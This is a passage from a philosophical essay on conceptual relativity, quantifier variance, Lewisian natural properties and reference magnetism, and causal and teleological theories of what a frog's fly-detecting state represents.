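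The atomist can state the last line of the table without counting "ways to choose" as things, although the line may appear to count them. Halvorson (2016), in *Quantifier variance without collapse*, avoids this by having the atomist generalize about pairs of individuals and treat the pair a, b as the same as b, a. In a world of three individuals, lists of three are enough. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such lists if repeats are allowed, and we group together lists that mention the same individuals. Three lists mention only one individual and form a group each, eighteen mention exactly two and form three groups of six, and the remaining six mention all three and form one group. That makes seven groups, and the atomist can state this using only variables for a, b and c.

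Both translations preserve truth across possible worlds. The mereologist's "There are exactly seven objects" is true in her language in exactly the worlds where the atomist's "There are exactly three objects" is true in his.

Each translation also loses something. When the atomist says "and there is nothing else", he may mean to reject sums, but in translation he says only that there are no other simple things, which mereologists already accept. Translating the mereologist into the atomist's language turns a statement about one thing into a statement about several, and this makes the mereologist's central doctrine trivial. "Any two things have a sum" becomes something like "If there are these things and those things, then there are these and those things together". A defender of Putnam will say this shows how little the two disagreed about, while a critic will say the translations have left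 out the disagreement.

### Are the descriptions incompatible?

The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen sides with the critic. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he refuses to call the two descriptions equally good, because they are "straightforwardly incompatible". If the atomist means that the world contains three simples and nothing else, then the mereologist, who thinks it contains something else, must think the atomist is wrong. Van Inwagen also doesn't see how convention could help. According to Marvan, he thinks we can't make sums exist by agreeing that they do, any more than we can make a Golden Mountain exist by postulating it.

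His charge of incompatibility is fair when the atomist is a philosopher who has considered sums and rejected them. It is much less convincing when the atomist is someone who looks into a bag and reports three coins, because that person hasn't taken a position on sums. The comparison with the Golden Mountain is also weaker than it looks, because an expedition could search for the mountain and fail to find it, while the atomist and the mereologist expect the same results from every search.

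Raatikainen thinks Putnam has confused languages with theories. Putnam writes as if anyone who chooses the Polish logician's language has to say that there are seven objects. Raatikainen replies that the language supplies only some vocabulary, chiefly the word "part", and that someone who rejects mereology can use the same vocabulary to deny that any two things have a sum. The four extra objects come from a postulate, which can be false.

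He is right that adding a word to a language never adds an object to the world. But suppose a community accepts as a postulate that any two things have a sum, teaches this to its children along with the word "thing", and would count no observation against it. We could then reasonably treat the postulate as part of what they mean by "there is", and not only as a hypothesis. If so, the atomist and the mereologist use the same words with different meanings, and Putnam's example doesn't rule this out.

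Putnam resisted the idea that the meaning changes. Marvan recounts Putnam's example of the sentence "There is too much coffee on the table", which can be about full mugs, a spill or bags of beans. Putnam thought that "coffee" means the same each time but that people use it differently, and that the same is true of "object". This seems to gain him little. If both speakers apply one notion of object to one world and get different totals, van Inwagen can again charge that their claims are incompatible. Conceptual relativity is easier to defend if the two speakers mean different things.

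### Quantifier variance

Eli Hirsch developed this version of the view and named it quantifier variance, after the logician's term for words such as "there is" and "every". In *Quantifier Variance*, Hirsch and Warren distinguish a modest form from a strong one. According to the modest form, there are possible languages with an expression that follows the same rules of inference as our "there is", but translating it as "there is" would make its speakers say false things all the time. According to the strong form, it is also true that when two such languages can express the same truth conditions, neither describes reality better. Theodore Sider, who thinks that one meaning of "there is" fits the world best, rejects this addition.

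Hirsch and Warren base their argument for the modest form on charity, the principle that we should interpret people so that their considered statements come out true, other things being equal. By that standard, the atomist and the mereologist each speak the truth in their own language, so their dispute is merely verbal. This doesn't mean that talking creates objects, since the planets existed before people invented the concept of a planet.

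Some of the possible languages are very strange. In one that Hirsch calls Contacti, two "objects" that touch each other exchange all their properties, including their locations and the matter they are made of. Contacti seems to have the same expressive power as English, since for anything we can say, its speakers can say something to the same effect. Hirsch and Warren concede that it is hard to imagine anyone speaking it as a first language, and that principles of meaning may exclude some of these languages.

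The best-known objection to quantifier variance is the collapse argument, which is meant to prove that two expressions that follow the rules for "there is" can't differ in meaning. We can call the mereologist's expression "there is-M" and the atomist's "there is-A".

1. There is-M something that has parts.
2. Call one such thing d. Then d has parts.
3. Therefore, there is-A something that has parts.

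The last step uses the standard rule that if a named thing has a property, then something has that property. But the atomist says nothing has parts. If the reasoning is sound, anything that exists in the mereologist's sense also exists in the atomist's sense.

Jared Warren replied in 2015 by asking which language the argument is in. The atomist can admit that the sentence "d has parts" is true in the mereologist's language without admitting, in his own, that d has parts. Hirsch and Warren give the analogy of a language just like English except that its word for sharks is "dogs". "Dogs live in the water" is true in that language, but it doesn't follow that dogs live in the water. If the argument is instead in the mereologist's language, "there is-A" becomes "there is a simple", as Halvorson points out, so step 3 would need the extra premise that d is simple, which is false.

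Eklund (2021), in *Collapse and the Varieties of Quantifier Variance*, doubts that this settles the matter. If both meanings are possible, it is natural to think that one language could have a word for each, and the collapse argument might then work in that language. Halvorson answers that logicians already use consistent languages with several existential quantifiers, each with its own sort of variable. An opponent might say that a quantifier tied to one sort of variable is restricted, so these languages do not contain two competing words for everything there is.

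According to Eklund, how much this matters depends on what a defender of quantifier variance wants to show. The weaker thesis is that there are two languages, one in which the atomist's characteristic sentences are true and one in which the mereologist's are. The stronger thesis adds that both languages contain genuine, unrestricted quantifiers with different meanings. Warren translates the mereologist's "there is an object" into the plural, and Eklund points out that this supports only the weaker thesis. On that translation, the mereologist is just talking about several things in an unusual way, not using a rival quantifier.

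The theory-relativity thesis requires only the weaker claim that two ways of dividing the world yield equally correct statements, whether or not a logician would classify both of their words for existence as quantifiers.

### Davidson on schemes that nobody could translate

If we can translate the mereologist's sentences into the atomist's, the two may not have different schemes. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson assumes that schemes differ only where translation fails. He argues that we can't make sense of such a failure, and so can't make sense of the idea of different schemes either.

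Davidson first considers a total failure of translation between languages. People who believe in conceptual schemes say either that a scheme organizes the world or that it fits it. But nobody can organize a closet without arranging the things in it. If an alien language organizes shoes and shirts, its speakers have words for them, which we can translate. Davidson thinks a theory that fits all the possible evidence is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would then be a language whose sentences are largely true but which we can't translate. To see whether this makes sense, he turns to Tarski's account of truth, which requires statements such as "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the sentence quoted in the first. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation.

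Partial failure of translation is a more realistic possibility. Davidson argues that we can't interpret people at all without assuming that they agree with us about most things. When some of their sentences still seem wrong, we can say that their concepts differ from ours or that their opinions do, and no evidence will force us to choose. He doesn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either.

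The step from truth to translation is the most doubtful. Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that people who never developed beyond a mental age of nine could not understand Maxwell's equations, even though the equations would still be true. There might be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds that of those people. Their language would contain truths we could never translate, and we seem to have understood that possibility just by describing it. Davidson could ask what would show us that their noises were a language, but that question is about evidence and doesn't make the possibility unintelligible.

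Putnam answered Davidson in 1987 with the world of three individuals. He rejected the assumption that different schemes must be untranslatable, because we can convert the atomist's statements into the mereologist's and back even though their inventories differ. This does meet Davidson's argument, but the more smoothly two schemes translate, the more their difference looks like the one between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which Davidson was happy to accept.

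### Geometry with points or with lines

We need a standard for when two theories that mention different objects mean the same thing. Putnam's standard was that we can define each theory's terms in the other's so that theorems translate into theorems. As Marvan notes, this is purely formal. A set of axioms for genetics and a set for number theory might meet it by accident, though one is about organisms and the other about numbers.

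Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, study a stricter test. They start from definitional equivalence, an older idea that requires each theory to define the other's vocabulary in a compatible way. For example, a theory of ordering can use either "less than" or "less than or equal to", because each relation is definable from the other. But these definitions only add vocabulary for the kinds of object a theory already has, and some theories that seem equivalent have different kinds of object. Alfred Tarski formulated Euclidean geometry with points alone, other mathematicians have used lines alone, and David Hilbert used both.

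Morita equivalence also allows us to define new kinds of object from a theory's existing ones. We can form pairs of objects, combine two kinds into one, select the objects that meet a condition, or treat related objects as a single object. Informally, two theories are Morita equivalent if we can turn them into the same theory by adding such definitions to each.

For plane geometry, we can get lines from points in three steps:

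1. Form all pairs of points.
2. Keep only the pairs whose two points are different.
3. Treat two pairs as one object whenever all their points lie in a row.

Each resulting object serves as a line. To get points from lines, we take pairs of lines that cross and treat two pairs as the same object whenever the lines in both pairs cross at the same place.

Barrett and Halvorson prove that a theory extended in this way "says no more" than the original. Anything that made the original theory true also makes the extended one true once we add the defined objects, and there is essentially only one way to add them. The extended theory implies nothing new in the old vocabulary, and statements in the new vocabulary translate back into the old, provided we specify how the new objects relate to the old ones. In *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity* (2016), they use similar notions of equivalence to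 make precise the claim that point geometry and line geometry are equally correct, and argue that this does not threaten realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees, on the grounds that the two geometries differ only in which objects they start from.

Halvorson applies the same test to the atomist and the mereologist. The atomist's theory can define the groups of individuals that play the part of sums, so the two theories are equivalent. Halvorson concludes that equivalent theories can posit different numbers of objects, and that there is sometimes no definite number of objects a theory is committed to. He accepts that the same method would extend the mereologist's theory beyond seven objects. An atomist can still say that he was only grouping lists together and never agreed that the groups were additional objects. Halvorson replies that the atomist's theory was already generalizing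 over the groups, and that a new quantifier only makes this explicit. That is a good reason to call the theories equivalent, but a realist can still hold that the shortest inventory is the accurate one.

Morita equivalence is a formal relation too. "There are exactly three planets" and "There are exactly three coins" have the same form, so a formal test can't tell them apart. To show that two theories have the same content, we also need to know that they describe the same situation. Marvan finds no neutral description that would establish this for Putnam's tiny world, and says we just grasp it. That seems too pessimistic, because the translations don't change "a", "b" and "red", and they match each sentence with one that is true in the same circumstances.

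Marvan gives a harder case from physics. Fermions, such as neutrons, can't share a quantum state, while any number of bosons, such as photons, can. Yet in certain numbers of dimensions, physicists can rewrite some theories about fermions as theories about bosons, and the rewritten theories account for the same observations. Putnam concluded that whether such a system consists of fermions or bosons is an artifact of the representation. Marvan regards this as a better example of conceptual relativity than sums, which look like an optional addition to ordinary objects. But he admits he can't prove that the two theories describe the same part of reality, since the conversion might be purely formal.

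### Is a scheme like a temperature scale?

These equivalences suggest a way to accept that every statement of content depends on a scheme while denying that the dependence matters. To state a temperature in degrees, we have to choose a scale, but the choice doesn't change the temperature, just as choosing feet or meters doesn't change a length. We convert a Celsius reading to Fahrenheit by multiplying it by 1.8 and adding 32. This changes ratios, since 20 is twice 10 but the corresponding Fahrenheit readings are 68 and 50. It preserves which of two things is hotter and whether two differences in temperature are equal. For example, the steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are both 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

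On this view, "There are seven objects" is like "twice as hot": it is correct within one scheme but isn't preserved by translation into another. Translation does preserve the claim that one individual is red and another is black. If a woman believes that there are three coins in a bag, and a mereologist reports her as believing in three simples and their sums, the two reports express the same content in different notations. The middle reading of the theory-relativity thesis would then be true, since several schemes give correct statements and nothing selects one of them. But the strong reading would be false, because the woman's belief represents whatever the translations share. Putnam could object that nobody can state this shared content without choosing a scheme, but the same is true of stating a temperature, which requires choosing a scale.

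If contents are truth conditions, this reply handles the three-or-seven case well. But it works only if each description can be fully translated into the other and the translations preserve everything that belongs to content.

On finer-grained views of content, two sentences that are true in the same circumstances may not say the same thing. Hirsch and Warren imagine a mereologist who sees a brown dog next to a green turtle and says, "There is something here that is partly brown and partly green." In English we can say that there is something brown and something green, but this doesn't seem to mean the same. They allow that English speakers may be unable to capture the exact content of her belief. They don't consider this a major problem because they are comparing languages as tools for describing the world. It is more serious when the question is what she represents. If contents are infons,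 hers contains the object dog+turtle, and no infon in our scheme does.

Sometimes translation doesn't preserve even the truth conditions. The atomist's translations replace each object with the simples that compose it. If matter divides without end, every part has smaller parts and there are no simples. The mereologist can describe many different worlds of this kind, some with red things in them and some without, but in the atomist's translation, every one of them contains nothing.

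Translation may also work in only one direction. Someone whose only word for the color is "blue" can't translate the two Russian words until he learns the difference between them, although a Russian can translate "blue" as "one or the other". There is no reason to limit content to what every possible scheme shares, which would leave very little because the crudest scheme would set the limit. If the person we are describing distinguishes the two colors, a report that treats them as one is wrong about when he is mistaken. In such cases there is a reason to prefer one scheme, which counts against premise 3, the claim that nothing selects one.

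Two descriptions with no translation between them aren't necessarily rivals either. Putnam distinguished conceptual relativity from what he called conceptual pluralism, in which quite different vocabularies describe the same thing. A physicist and a decorator can both describe the furniture in a study, and their descriptions can be true together even though nobody knows how to turn the decorator's into the physicist's.

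The theory-relativity thesis therefore depends on schemes that fit a system's behavior equally well but differ on when the system is in error. Two of the rival reports of the frog's state, "fly" and "small dark moving thing", differ in this way. No formula converts one into the other, so an opponent of the thesis can't use the comparison with temperature here and has to find something that favors one of the two reports.

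## Whether the world has divisions of its own

The world might have divisions of its own that make one report better than another. Barwise and Perry warned that a theory's categories can cut across the grain of things, which suggests that such divisions exist. If they do, premise 3 of the main argument (that nothing further selects a scheme) is false, because a scheme that follows these divisions is better than one that doesn't.

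### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known example of a property that seems not to match the world's own divisions. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, such as January 1, 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. All the emeralds people have examined so far have been green, so they have all been grue as well.

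Goodman's puzzle was about prediction. Our observations seem to support "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well, but any emerald that stays in the ground until 2100 is green according to the first and blue according to the second.

A parallel puzzle arises about meaning. Everything people have examined and correctly called "green" has also been grue, so the word's past applications don't show which property it stands for. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) discusses Saul Kripke's version from arithmetic. "Quaddition" gives the same results as addition unless one of the numbers exceeds a certain bound, in which case the answer is 5. If the bound is higher than any number a student has added, all her work so far fits both operations.

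The example of green and grue supports premise 2 better than the example of cats and cherries did. Both properties belong to the emerald the speaker is looking at, so we can't exclude grue by requiring words to refer to things in the speaker's surroundings. An emerald can also be green without being grue, so the difference isn't just one of notation.

### Natural properties

Lewis uses "property" for any class of things, actual or merely possible, however miscellaneous. He writes that properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well." Any two things share infinitely many of them and differ in infinitely many others, whether the two are perfect duplicates or completely unlike.

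Lewis therefore distinguishes a small minority of properties as natural, meaning that they mark real divisions. Things that share a natural property resemble each other in some respect, and a thing's natural properties help determine what it can cause. Lewis needed the difference between natural and other properties to be objective and to come in degrees, but he left open what explains it. The explanation might be that natural properties correspond to universals, entities wholly present in each thing that has them, or the difference might be a basic fact that nothing explains.

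In Lewis's view, the perfectly natural properties are those that fundamental physics discovers, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more briefly we can define them in terms of these. The definitions of "cat" and "pencil" would be very long, but those of most miscellaneous classes would be far longer. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, suggests counting the connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not", in a property's shortest definition. The fewer there are, the more natural the property. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each scores 0, and having both scores 1.

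Green isn't perfectly natural, but grue is even less natural, because its definition seems to need the definitions of green and blue and a clause about examination. Lewis makes the same point about quaddition, which he calls "worse by a disjunction" than addition.

### Weighing fit against naturalness

Lewis used natural properties to answer Putnam's model-theoretic argument. He proposed that the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances how well it fits the way speakers use the language against how natural its referents are. Philosophers call this reference magnetism. Lewis took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist but recommended it to realists.

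The proposal favors the ordinary interpretation over permuted ones, which fit use equally well. Under a permuted interpretation, "runs" applies to the substitutes of runners, so its definition has to include the definition of running and also say how to find the substitutes. The proposal also favors green over grue. When two candidates fit equally well, naturalness decides between them even if it is given very little weight.

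The weight we give to naturalness matters when it conflicts with fit. For example, people once called whales fish. Did their word "fish" refer to fish, so that they were wrong about whales, or to the wider class of fish and whales? Suppose they accepted 100 sentences containing the word. The first interpretation makes 94 of them true, and the second makes all 100 true. Suppose also that the shortest definition of "fish" has 8 connectives and that of "whale" has 7, so that "fish or whale" has 16. We can score each candidate by taking its fit and subtracting its length multiplied by a weight:

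| Candidate | Fit | Length | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 0.75 | Score at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 94 | 8 | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| Fish or whale | 100 | 16 | 92 | 88 | 84 |

The word refers to both fish and whales at a weight of 0.5, which makes its users right, but only to fish at a weight of 1, which makes them wrong. At 0.75, the two candidates are tied.

*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) describes a real case that favors giving naturalness some weight. Before the twentieth century, physicists' use of "mass" fitted both rest mass and relativistic mass (which includes energy of motion) about equally well. Hartry Field concluded that the word didn't determinately refer to either. But physicists now regard rest mass as the more interesting quantity, and we usually want to say, as reference magnetism predicts, that Newton was talking about it all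 along and got some things wrong.

Lewis admitted that the correct weight is vague, so he expected some indeterminacy to remain. If every weight from 0.5 to 1 is acceptable, nothing determines what "fish" used to mean. The middle reading of the theory-relativity thesis, on which several schemes are equally correct and nothing selects one, would then be true of a few close rivals but not of green and grue. This defense works only if theorists do not choose the range of acceptable weights to suit their own purposes. If they do, the selection depends on them, much as it does in Egan's account.

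### Structure beyond properties

To measure the length of a definition, we need both a list of natural properties and a language to write the definition in, with words such as "and", "not" and "every". Williams reads Lewis as simply adding a standard set of logical words to the list. Theodore Sider goes further in *Writing the Book of the World*. He extends the distinction between natural and unnatural to every category of expression, so that we can ask whether "there is" matches the structure of the world, just as we can ask whether "has charge" does. In the resulting ideal language, which philosophers call Ontologese, every word stands for something perfectly natural.

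If Sider is right, the atomist and the mereologist may not be equally correct. Even though we can translate between their languages, one meaning of "there is" may match the world's structure better than the other.

Sider's extension also excludes some interpretations that natural properties alone do not. Suppose someone interprets "everything" as ranging over only a small part of what exists. Williams points out that a theory about natural properties gives us no reason to reject this, since "everything" doesn't stand for a property. He suggests a reason to reject it that doesn't require Sider's metaphysics. Wanting there to be no suffering is different from wanting there to be none in a certain region, and it matters to us that we can want the first.

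Williams's reason works because the two interpretations give the sentence different truth conditions. It doesn't help with the atomist and the mereologist, because their sentences have matching truth conditions. For that case we would need Sider's claim that one quantifier is objectively better. Sider argues that we should believe in the structure our best theories need. That may justify believing in some quantifier, but physics would make the same predictions with the atomist's quantifier or the mereologist's.

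### Interpretations in arithmetic

Permuted interpretations are less natural than the ordinary interpretation because we build them from it, which makes them more complicated. Williams (2007), however, constructs a rival without starting from the ordinary one.

He considers a simple form of reference magnetism, on which an interpretation fits if it makes true everything a community treats as too obvious to question. If these obvious truths could all hold in a world of n things, for some finite n, then they have an interpretation in the natural numbers, as in Putnam's argument, though here the numbers below n are enough.

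Suppose a language's only predicate is "dog" and its speakers accept only two sentences, "Some things are dogs" and "Some things are not dogs". We can make both true by letting the language be about 0 and 1 and letting "dog" apply only to 0. The definition "is identical to 0" has no connectives, while a definition of "dog" in terms of quarks would be enormous. For a realistic language, we would have to list a great many numbers for each predicate, but the lists would have some finite total length, m, which wouldn't depend on what dogs or other things are made of.

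The length of the ordinary interpretation does depend on this. Williams imagines a world just like ours except that the counterparts of our quarks have smaller parts, and only those parts have the perfectly natural properties, so every definition of an everyday property is longer. With enough further layers beneath these parts, the ordinary interpretation becomes longer than m. The people in that world behave just as we do, in surroundings that look the same, but the theory implies that their words refer to numbers. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean. He adds that ours may be one of them, since nobody knows whether our ordinary interpretation is longer than m.

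The obvious repair is to allow natural properties at larger scales, including those of biology and geology. If being a dog is natural in its own right, its naturalness doesn't depend on how many levels of physics lie below quarks. In his 2011 paper, Williams worries that anyone who counts biological properties as natural may have to count psychological ones too, and perhaps even the relation of reference, in which case the theory would be using reference to explain reference.

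We could also stop measuring definitions and treat it as a basic fact that one property is more natural than another. But the theory has to compare whole interpretations, and comparisons between single properties may not add up. Suppose three interpretations differ over "rock", "tree" and "human", and that we rank their referents for each word from most to least natural:

| Word | Most natural | Middle | Least natural |
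|---|---|---|---|
| "Rock" | A | B | C |
| "Tree" | B | C | A |
| "Human" | C | A | B |

Interpretation A beats B on two words out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Without a further rule, none of the three is best.

Another repair is to measure the length of definitions in English instead of in the language of physics, so that "dog" has a short definition because English has a word for dogs. Williams objects that this gives the wrong results for other languages. If French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", the theory will probably still imply that "vert" means green. Accepting this repair would also mean conceding the main point of the theory-relativity thesis, because we would favor the divisions in English only because they are ours.

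### From words to thoughts

Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues that Pythagorean worlds don't threaten Lewis's own theory, which begins with people's beliefs and desires. In his example, O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels walks to the fridge. If the sentence were about numbers, it wouldn't have given Daniels a reason to go there. An interpretation has to make sense of what people do, as well as make the sentences they accept true.

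This is a good reply if Daniels's beliefs and desires are already about beer, but we can ask what makes them about beer. Lewis showed that the same problem arises for beliefs and desires. His proof uses possible worlds that match in everything a person observes and does but differ in other ways. *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. In one world the soup remains soup, and in another it turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking.

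A sensible interpretation might say that, if she orders, Mary gives the first world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the second a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0. The expected value of ordering is then

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

A perverse interpretation swaps the worlds, so that Mary expects soup that turns into a kangaroo and wants that. The expected value is still 9, so both interpretations explain her order equally well.

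This permutes worlds instead of objects, and it gives premise 2 support it lacked before. Reinterpreting words required a representation with separate parts, but swapping worlds doesn't, because Lewis assigns content to whole states according to what causes them and what they cause. The two interpretations also attribute plainly different desires to Mary. But the method requires a creature with both beliefs and desires, so that a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. A frog's tongue-shooting state probably doesn't belong to such a system.

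Lewis excludes the perverse interpretation with a principle of charity, which says that we should attribute attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived Mary's life. He thinks this favors natural contents, such as beliefs about green things over beliefs about grue things. Schwarz doubts that we need naturalness for this. We already know from ordinary psychology that people don't want soup that turns into a kangaroo, just as we know that they don't have a basic desire for a saucer of mud, although mud is no less natural than soup. This would exclude the perverse interpretation of Mary, but knowing what humans normally want is less helpful for interpreting a creature very unlike us.

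Philosophers also disagree about whether Lewis accepted reference magnetism for words. Schwarz argues that Lewis defended it only as the best answer to Putnam on Putnam's own terms. According to Schwarz, Lewis thought the meanings of sentences depend on conventions, which depend on beliefs and expectations. Weatherson agrees that naturalness affects meaning only by affecting which thoughts are reasonable, though he considers "use plus naturalness" a useful rule of thumb.

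Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride replied that Lewis's conventions fix the truth conditions of whole sentences but not the referents of words, leaving those for reference magnetism to settle. They also cited Lewis's letters, including one from 2001 in which he says that determinate content requires reference magnetism. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, answered that the letters are compatible with an indirect role for naturalness. But he conceded that one of Lewis's footnotes, which describes some things as by nature more eligible than others to be referents, counts against his reading. The dispute has little effect on premise 3, because both sides accept that Lewis gave naturalness a role in determining what people think. That role would be enough to favor some schemes over others.

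### One kind of naturalness or several

Lewis held that natural properties explain resemblance, help identify the laws of nature, justify predictions and determine content. Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne question whether any single distinction among properties can play every role that philosophers have given naturalness.

Weatherson argues that one kind of naturalness matters for metaphysics and another for prediction, and that content depends on the second. Colors do little to explain objective resemblance and have no central place in the laws of nature, yet we can easily make predictions about them, such as that the next emerald will be green. Being an electron has a much better claim to be natural in the metaphysical sense, but Weatherson doubts that we could reasonably generalize from one electron to others without first knowing that electrons form a natural kind.

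Weatherson allows that the kind of naturalness involved in prediction may depend on which properties humans use to make predictions. If so, it is harder to claim that the world selects the scheme, because the favored scheme may be favored only for creatures who generalize as we do, and not for a Martian who noticed entirely different uniformities. A realist could reply that the world determines whose predictions succeed. That is true in the long run, but people who predict that emeralds will be grue will do as well as everyone else until 2100.

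In *No Work for a Theory of Universals* (2015), M. Eddon and Christopher Meacham try to do without perfectly natural properties. They begin with versions of Lewis's theory of laws that don't use these properties, and look for similar versions of his other theories, including his theory of reference. Some philosophers, for example, measure the simplicity of laws relative to the vocabulary of a particular science. A similar theory of reference could still favor green over grue, but only relative to a vocabulary, so it wouldn't show that the world has divisions of its own.

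### Does the ranking already need a scheme?

The comparison between green and grue seems to depend on which words we start with. "Bleen" applies to blue things examined before 2100 and to green things not examined before then. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" as "grue and examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined before 2100". Her definition is as long as our definition of "grue", so length favors green only if we start with "green" and "blue".

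The choice of logical words matters too. If we use "and" and "not", we need one connective to define "A and B" and two to define "not both A and B". But logicians can also make do with a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, where A | B means "not both A and B". We then need one connective for "not both A and B", but three for "A and B":

(A | B) | (A | B).

So which of the two properties is more natural depends on the connectives we choose.

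Williams adapts a challenge from Field to make the problem general. He imagines two theorists. Sensible Sandy measures the length of definitions from Lewis's natural properties. Crazy Cate measures it from permuted versions of those properties, so in her theory words refer to substitutes for their usual referents. Both theories give every sentence the same truth conditions, so the challenge is to explain what makes Sandy's better.

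Field answers that "reference" in English means the relation Sandy describes, but that our interest in this relation is ultimately a convention, like driving on the right. Williams adds that some conventions are better than others. A country could have its drivers switch sides at noon, but this would be complicated and dangerous, and Cate's theory is similarly more complicated than it needs to be. But Cate can also measure simplicity from her own starting point, and by that measure Sandy's theory is the complicated one. A realist who wants to say that she is using the wrong measure needs something like Sider's view that inquiry aims both at true beliefs and at thinking in terms that match the world's structure.

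Lewis's reply to Putnam also applies to Cate. Lewis requires the referents to be natural, not merely to be counted as natural by someone's theory. We need a scheme to say that charge is more natural than its permuted counterpart, but it doesn't follow that the scheme makes charge more natural.

That defends the consistency of Lewis's view, but it isn't evidence that natural properties exist. A realist can point to the success of physics, or to the hypothesis that different learners find the same abstractions, if that turns out to be true. This evidence is more persuasive for the difference between green and grue than for the choice between "and" and the Sheffer stroke. Williams is content to call that choice a convention.

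### If one scheme is privileged

If natural properties exist and help to determine content, the weak reading of the theory-relativity thesis is still true, because anyone who states a content has to use some scheme. But one scheme is then privileged, and premise 3 is false except for close rivals such as the two candidates for "fish". The middle reading therefore fails in most cases, and the main argument no longer supports the strong reading, that there is no fact about what is represented apart from a scheme.

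Temperature scales again provide a comparison. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so it makes sense to say in kelvins that one thing is twice as hot as another. People can still use Celsius, but they have a reason to treat its zero as arbitrary. The size of a kelvin is also arbitrary, and the choice between some logical words might likewise be arbitrary even in the best scheme.

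A privileged scheme doesn't directly give us the right report of the frog's state, since nobody thinks the state represents the masses and charges of particles. We still have to compare "fly" with "small dark moving thing". If only the properties of fundamental physics are perfectly natural, the second may well have the shorter definition. If biology has natural properties of its own, "fly" may be more natural. In either case, naturalness has to be weighed against fit. A frog doesn't accept sentences, so fit must depend on what causes its state and what the state does for the frog.

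## Whether causes and functions settle what is represented

The state that makes a frog shoot out its tongue has causes and effects whether or not anyone describes them. These may be enough to fix what the state represents. If so, premise 3 of the main argument is false, because the causes and effects single out one scheme for dividing the world over its rivals.

The leading candidates are still flies, frog food and small dark moving things. They disagree about when the frog is mistaken, and not only in the case of a lead pellet:

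| What sets off R | If R represents flies | If R represents frog food | If R represents small dark moving things |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A poisonous fly | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |
| A flying scrap of meat | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| A blow to the head | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

### Causes

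The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010), such theories start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. On this proposal, R represents flies because flies cause R.

But pellets cause R too. If a state represents whatever causes it, R represents flies or pellets, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is right. The same reasoning rules out error in any creature, since whatever triggers a state becomes part of its content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "flies or pellets". It can arise even when nobody is in error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can make someone think of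 dogs. That person hasn't mistaken the question for a dog, but a causal theory still has to explain why the thought isn't partly about the question.

The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested in 1981 that only the causes at work during a learning period determine what a state represents. Critics replied that a pellet would have triggered the state during that period too, if one had appeared. Besides, a frog may not need to learn its reflex.

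Jerry Fodor's solution, published in 1987 and refined in 1990, was to ask which causes depend on which. A large rat on a dark night may make someone think "cat". Rats have this effect only because cats do, so if cats stopped causing the thought, rats would stop too. But cats would go on causing it even if better street lighting stopped rats from doing so. Because the dependence runs in only one direction, the thought is about cats, and the person who saw the rat was wrong.

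On Fodor's account, R seems to represent small dark moving things. If these stopped setting off R, flies would stop too, but if all flies turned white, other small dark things would still set it off. The account therefore allows for mistakes, but it doesn't count the frog's response to the pellet as one. Small dark things also set off R only by casting a certain pattern on the frog's retina, so the same reasoning suggests that R represents the pattern. Egan adds that Fodor's final version needs three conditions, none of them very intuitive, and still doesn't rule out Quine's alternatives, such as fly stages. Flies could not stop setting off R while fly stages continued to do so.

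### Biological functions

Causes alone don't distinguish what a state does from what it is for, but biological functions do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because pumping helped their ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that has stopped still has this function but is failing to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* defines teleological theories as those on which the content of a representation depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. On these theories, misrepresentation is likewise a kind of failure to perform a function.

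Dretske adopted a theory of this kind in the 1980s. Suppose a state in an animal's brain correlates with a peanut being on the animal's left. The animal gets peanuts when it reaches left in that state, and learns to do so. The correlation helps explain why the state now controls the reaching, and for Dretske this gives the state the function of indicating that a peanut is on the left.

Fodor objected that selection can't make fine enough distinctions. If every small dark moving thing in the frog's evolutionary past was a fly, and every fly was a small dark moving thing, then frogs that detected one detected the other. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) replies that selection is a causal process, and that two properties that always occur together can have different effects. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy that sifts balls through holes. If the smallest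 balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. In the same way, flies kept frogs alive because they were nutritious, not because they were dark.

This seems to favor food, which is Ruth Millikan's answer. She looks at the systems that use R and asks what condition explains their past success. When R made the tongue shoot out and food was in its path, the frog's stomach received something it could use.

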